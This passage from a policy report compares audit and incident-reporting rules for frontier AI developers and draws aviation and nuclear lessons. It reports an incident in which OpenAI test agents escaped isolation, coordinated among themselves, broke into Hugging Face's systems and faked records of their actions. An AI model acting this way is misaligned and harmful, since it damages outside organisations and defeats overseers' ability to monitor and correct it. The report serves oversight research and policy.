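| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | 1 January 2027 | None, with similar disclosure | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
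| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | Auditors must register and follow independence rules | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and verifiers that want official status | Agency to act by 1 January 2028 | Voluntary for developers | None for developers that stay out |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | August 2025, with fines possible under the AI Act from August 2026 | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
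| White House Accord | Six companies | Signed 29 September 2026, no deadline | An outside auditor or evaluator | None |
| Embedded evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | September 2026 | Evaluators working inside the company | None |

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the third state to regulate the safety of large AI developers and the first to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

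The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including compliance with its framework, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass.

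The law sets several conditions for the audit:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results.
- The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
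- The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls in detail, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

These conditions are stricter than anything AI developers have faced, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

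The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI. It does not provide for accreditation, a cooling-off period or a body to inspect the auditors' work, and its penalties for a missing or misleading audit apply to developers. The state receives a redacted copy of the report. The law also grants access to "materials" but does not mention interviews or tests of the model, although METR needed both documents and conversations with staff for its findings.

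An auditor who used this access fully for several months could probably reach AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, when judging whether the developer followed its framework. An auditor who spent a few weeks reading documents and reached AAL-1 might also satisfy the law, because it specifies no level of assurance. The law also sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the first results may not appear until late 2028 or later.

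The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about the same amount. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The fine is less likely to make a developer comply than concern about what customers and investors would think of a missing audit.

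A smaller company, such as a start-up with $400 million in revenue, would not have to hire an auditor even if it trained the most dangerous model in the world. It would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents.

### Disclosure in California and New York

The Illinois law follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three require large developers to publish a framework and release a report with each new model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the older laws as relying on documents that developers write about themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires yearly independent audits.

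SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to third-party assessment in their frameworks, and to summarise in the report on each new model how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can comply by disclosing that, so these laws do not by themselves support any level of assurance. They still help auditors, because published rules give outsiders something definite to check and the state can penalise false statements about those rules.

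### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two further laws in September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors, which the state's Government Operations Agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before they sell or carry out any audit the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove auditors from the register.

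Registered auditors may not conduct an audit if they have a business or personal interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not look for a job with the company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions of the bill included a 12-month cooling-off period before and after an audit, but the official summary of the final law does not. Going by that summary, an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

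AB 1405 is closer to registration than to accreditation. According to its official summary, auditors supply information about themselves, but the summary doesn't mention any test of their skills. The agency investigates alleged violations, while the PCAOB re-examines audits that nobody has complained about. A careless audit could go unnoticed under California's system because only the auditor and a satisfied client would know how little the auditor did. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them.

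The second law covers auditors' competence and standards. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating independent verification organisations, which would have to demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards, which makes it the nearest thing in American law to an audit standards board. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, so no developer has to use one of these organisations.

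An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, the kind of bargain that Keller Scholl criticised. The final summary contains no such protection. Without it, developers have less incentive to shop for a lenient verifier, but they also lose one of the main reasons to volunteer for certification.

Neither law sets how deep an audit must go. California's register could support any level from AAL-1 upward, depending on the audit, and the level a verification organisation could reach will depend on standards the agency has yet to develop. The laws' dates are also poorly aligned, because developers in Illinois must start hiring auditors a year before California's register has to open.

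### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice promised to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models that pose systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

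The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help create more. The evaluators examine the model, not the company's management, so their work would normally support AAL-1. The Code lets the developer choose the evaluator.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, far more than the American penalties. But the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself, since the Code has no penalties.

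### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive was among those who attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

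The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The areas covered include cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
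4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The fourth layer is a committee modeled on financial auditing, where a similar committee oversees the auditor. It could address a failure seen at Boeing, where managers knew for years that staff were not recording when they removed parts. However, the Accord has the committee receive the auditor's reports but not hire the auditor.

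In the third layer, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs a filter to block half of all requests for help with hacking, and the filter does so, an auditor could accurately report that the filter operates as intended without saying whether half is enough.

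The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and does not require companies to publish the auditors' reports. It also leaves the auditors' qualifications, independence and methods undefined. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor. A company could comply by commissioning either an AAL-1 review or a much deeper one, and the public might not learn which it chose.

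The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Companies that write the standards for their own audits have a reason to make them easy to meet. Crowell & Moring say that cooperation between competitors may also break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The Accord may be a step towards legislation. The signatories accept that it may "over time" make sense to turn their commitments into law, and Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent evaluation. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027. Illinois would let a developer meet a designated federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard included independent audits at least as strict. The Accord seems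 unlikely to qualify, because it is not a law or regulation and has no mechanism for reporting incidents.

### The auditing firms' complaint

Some firms that hope to do this work say the Accord needs rules for assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, because nobody has defined who may conduct one or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, an evaluator might help design a company's controls and then report favourably on those controls. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of the assessors' work.

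Another professional auditor makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both have a commercial interest in the answer. Schellman, which Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance, so requiring accreditation would bring it customers and could shut out unaccredited competitors, including nonprofit research groups. That is a reason to be cautious about the remedy, but anyone can confirm the complaint by reading the one-page Accord. Desai also concedes that assurance experience does not qualify a firm to judge how a model behaves, and that technical evaluators are not automatically qualified to audit a company's management. A team with both kinds of expertise would be better qualified than an accounting firm or a research group working alone.

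### Pledges to host embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. The resulting arrangements, such as METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, go deeper than most of the laws require. They could support AAL-2 on a narrow question, such as whether a company's models could secretly work against it.

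The pledges leave the terms to private contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, decide which subjects are off limits, and can decline to renew an arrangement. Neither has promised to delay a release because of what an evaluator finds. Even an unpaid evaluator who wants the arrangement renewed has some reason to avoid a public dispute with the company.

State law gives these promises a little backing. Illinois and California forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore face a penalty for falsely claiming that its evaluators had full access, but probably not for openly ending the arrangement.

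## What should be in place for the accidents that audits do not prevent?

A developer could pass every audit that Illinois will require and still cause a disaster. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect some accidents, so they decide in advance who will investigate, who can stop operations, how to protect people nearby and who will pay the victims. AI developers and governments have only begun to do the same.

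### Investigators who do not assign blame

Annex 13 to the international treaty on civil aviation requires the country where an airliner crashes to open an investigation whose only purpose is to prevent more accidents. Courts can assign blame separately. Countries where the aircraft was designed, built or registered may take part in the investigation. The investigators send them a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish a final one within a year.

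In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transportation accidents. It can subpoena evidence, but it can't punish anyone or write safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules for aviation, so the board has none of its own to defend when an accident reveals a flaw in them. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers to help the investigators, but the board does not let them send lawyers or insurers. The law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so engineers risk less by admitting a mistake.

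No public body has this role for AI. After an accident, the developer decides whether to let outside investigators in and what they may examine, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many found ways to exchange messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

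Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over two and a half days. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, which sent three researchers. The table compares their investigation with one by the NTSB.

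| | Airline crash in the United States | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The NTSB, by law | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets its scope | The NTSB | OpenAI |
| Evidence | Anything the NTSB can subpoena, including flight recorders | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Who controls the report | The NTSB | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
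| Time to the main report | Usually one to two years | Less than seven weeks after the attack |

The researchers first arrived on 29 July for a planned two-day visit. They then had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and eventually gave them nearly every transcript from agents that had used the main message board. METR says the extra data substantially deepened its understanding. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the published account would have been much weaker, and no outsider could have required OpenAI to give more access.

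OpenAI's terms excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and whether the company's safeguards and planned fixes would work. The researchers couldn't run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Much of that was used to run AI agents that read the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not notice them lying about what they read, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

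METR also knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. It admits that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about discouraging invitations, because an airline cannot refuse to let it investigate.

### What OpenAI published and changed

OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, at 37 and 91 pages respectively according to Fortune (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

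OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting online in late May. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but OpenAI reports that the on-call employees advised there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared software service. OpenAI repaired the service, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

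OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not been running them on these tests. It now requires them for any training or testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also isolated its test systems more strictly and paused some training.

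The 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June. OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI can also relax these rules whenever it likes.

OpenAI's disclosure did help another developer, because it prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own models' break-ins.

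Two bills in Congress would create something closer to the NTSB. One, from Senator Edward Markey, would set up a five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies now largely investigate themselves, which critics see as a conflict of interest. The other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act of November 2026, would put a board inside the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. That board would have no enforcement powers and would not assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

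Such a board could be easy to disband if it sat inside CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. An earlier board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, belonged to the same department, which dismissed all of the board's members in January 2025.

### Reporting near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

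The United States set up a confidential reporting system soon afterwards. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

The new AI laws work differently. They require companies to report serious incidents to the government, which can penalise those that don't.

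| Rules | Deadline for reporting | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights or the developer loses control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Similar events |
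| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |

The definitions in California's AI safety law left a large gap, so OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, one of the most informative AI accidents so far. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting. The attack injured nobody, and under the definitions set out in *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026), deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

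The EU Code might have covered the break-in as a cybersecurity breach, with a five-day deadline. But the AI Act applies to models on the European market, and OpenAI never released the model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

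A lower threshold would still leave out much of what the aviation system collects. An engineer who wrongly advised a colleague to leave a test running has nowhere to report the mistake confidentially. California protects employees from retaliation if they disclose a catastrophic risk, but that mainly helps people who report their employer rather than their own mistakes. Markey's bill includes a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses in cybersecurity, which could collect such accounts if AI companies' staff trusted it.

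### Who can order a halt

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash, when most other countries had already done so. The NRC can act before an accident happens. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room.

California's AI law provides for fines but not shutdowns. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but such an order would not stop a test inside an American laboratory. In June and July, only OpenAI could decide to stop the hacking tests.

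The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would also require companies to report safety incidents and replace state laws on frontier safety.

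The proposed threshold for suspension is probably too high to prevent accidents like the one in July. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw an odd alert but no sign of imminent catastrophe, so an official with the same information would have had no grounds to intervene. The NRC did not have to show that a meltdown was imminent at Peach Bottom. With a lower threshold, officials would sometimes halt harmless work. But pausing an internal test for a few days costs much less than grounding a fleet, so a regulator could reasonably act on less evidence.

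A halt also has to be possible, and it is not for a model that the public has already downloaded, such as gpt-oss.

### Protecting people nearby

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required detailed emergency plans around American reactors. The plans cover how to warn, shelter and evacuate residents within about 10 miles and, within about 50 miles, how to keep contaminated food and water from reaching people. A plant's operator must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and must rehearse the plans with them at least every two years.

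California's AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. For an AI model that can reach computers anywhere, planners have to prepare the likely targets rather than a fixed area, such as the 10-mile emergency zone around a US nuclear plant. Hospitals can keep backups offline, for example, and power companies can practise running equipment by hand.

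Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew about it, so a victim's own defences can work when the developer's fail. This is only moderately reassuring, because a small hospital doesn't have the security engineers that a technology company like Hugging Face has.

Emergency measures can also do harm, as the evacuation around Fukushima did. If a hospital or power company relies on an AI service, cutting it off suddenly could endanger people, so the shutdown plan should cover how these organizations would manage without it.

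### Who pays

American nuclear operators must arrange money for victims before they run a reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this in two layers:

1. Since 2024, the owner of each large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.

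The second layer comes to roughly $15 billion across about 95 reactors. The industry is not liable for damages beyond the two layers, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. Fukushima cost more than ten times that $15 billion, though its total includes more than payments to victims.

The second layer gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the cap leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for the worst accidents, which weakens operators' incentive to prevent them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself, but they still see a use for one in AI as a reward for developers that adopt rigorous safety standards and obtain federal certification. That would be a fair exchange only if certification were hard to get, since easy certification would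 leave a developer with less to lose from an accident and no more reason to be careful.

Neither California nor New York requires AI developers to carry insurance, and some insurers are reducing their coverage of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A company that uses a chatbot may therefore no longer be covered for the chatbot's mistakes. Insurers also have little data for pricing coverage of a catastrophe. If 12 developers formed a pool like the nuclear industry's, each would have to promise $1.25 billion to raise $15 billion.

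Without special rules, victims in the United States usually have to prove negligence. Kierans and colleagues point out that following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. A court might similarly decide that a developer should have monitored its hacking tests even if its competitors didn't. Victims can also cite voluntary safety standards as evidence of what was reasonable, so those standards can acquire some legal force.

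The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Its revised rules on defective products cover software sold from 9 December 2026 and do not require victims to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim under them, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a developer worth $100 billion risks causing $1 trillion of damage, it can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Compulsory insurance would help with accidents small enough for insurers to cover, because a careless developer would pay a higher premium before anything went wrong. It would do little about the largest disasters, which no insurer could pay for.

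### When accidents are too rare or too terrible to learn from

Airlines could learn from crashes because the industry survived each one and there were enough of them to show which precautions worked. Even one AI disaster that killed millions of people would be unacceptable, and it might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

People often argue that near misses can teach the same lessons as accidents with less harm. When something goes wrong at a reactor, NRC analysts calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage through further equipment failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The NRC put the chance that this would have led to core damage at about 6 in 1,000. By adding up such figures, the NRC can tell whether the risk of a meltdown is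 rising without waiting for one to happen.

AI developers have many near misses to study, but nobody has a model of AI accidents good enough to calculate how close the July break-in came to something worse. Experiments could help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have done something more severe in different circumstances, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. METR could not run those experiments on the main model in the Hugging Face case.

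People also learn nothing from near misses that they explain away. NASA took the shuttle's damaged seals as a sign that the damage was acceptable, and OpenAI had several warnings before July.

Developers face a harder problem because they learn mostly from models that fail visibly. The agents in July left tens of thousands of messages behind, but they also researched how to fake or delete records of their actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. These were all small experiments and easy to spot, although METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. An airliner does not tamper with its flight recorder, but a model might tamper with its own records. If a model learned to hide its misbehaviour reliably, investigators would never find out about its near misses, and developers could come close to a disaster many times without knowing it.
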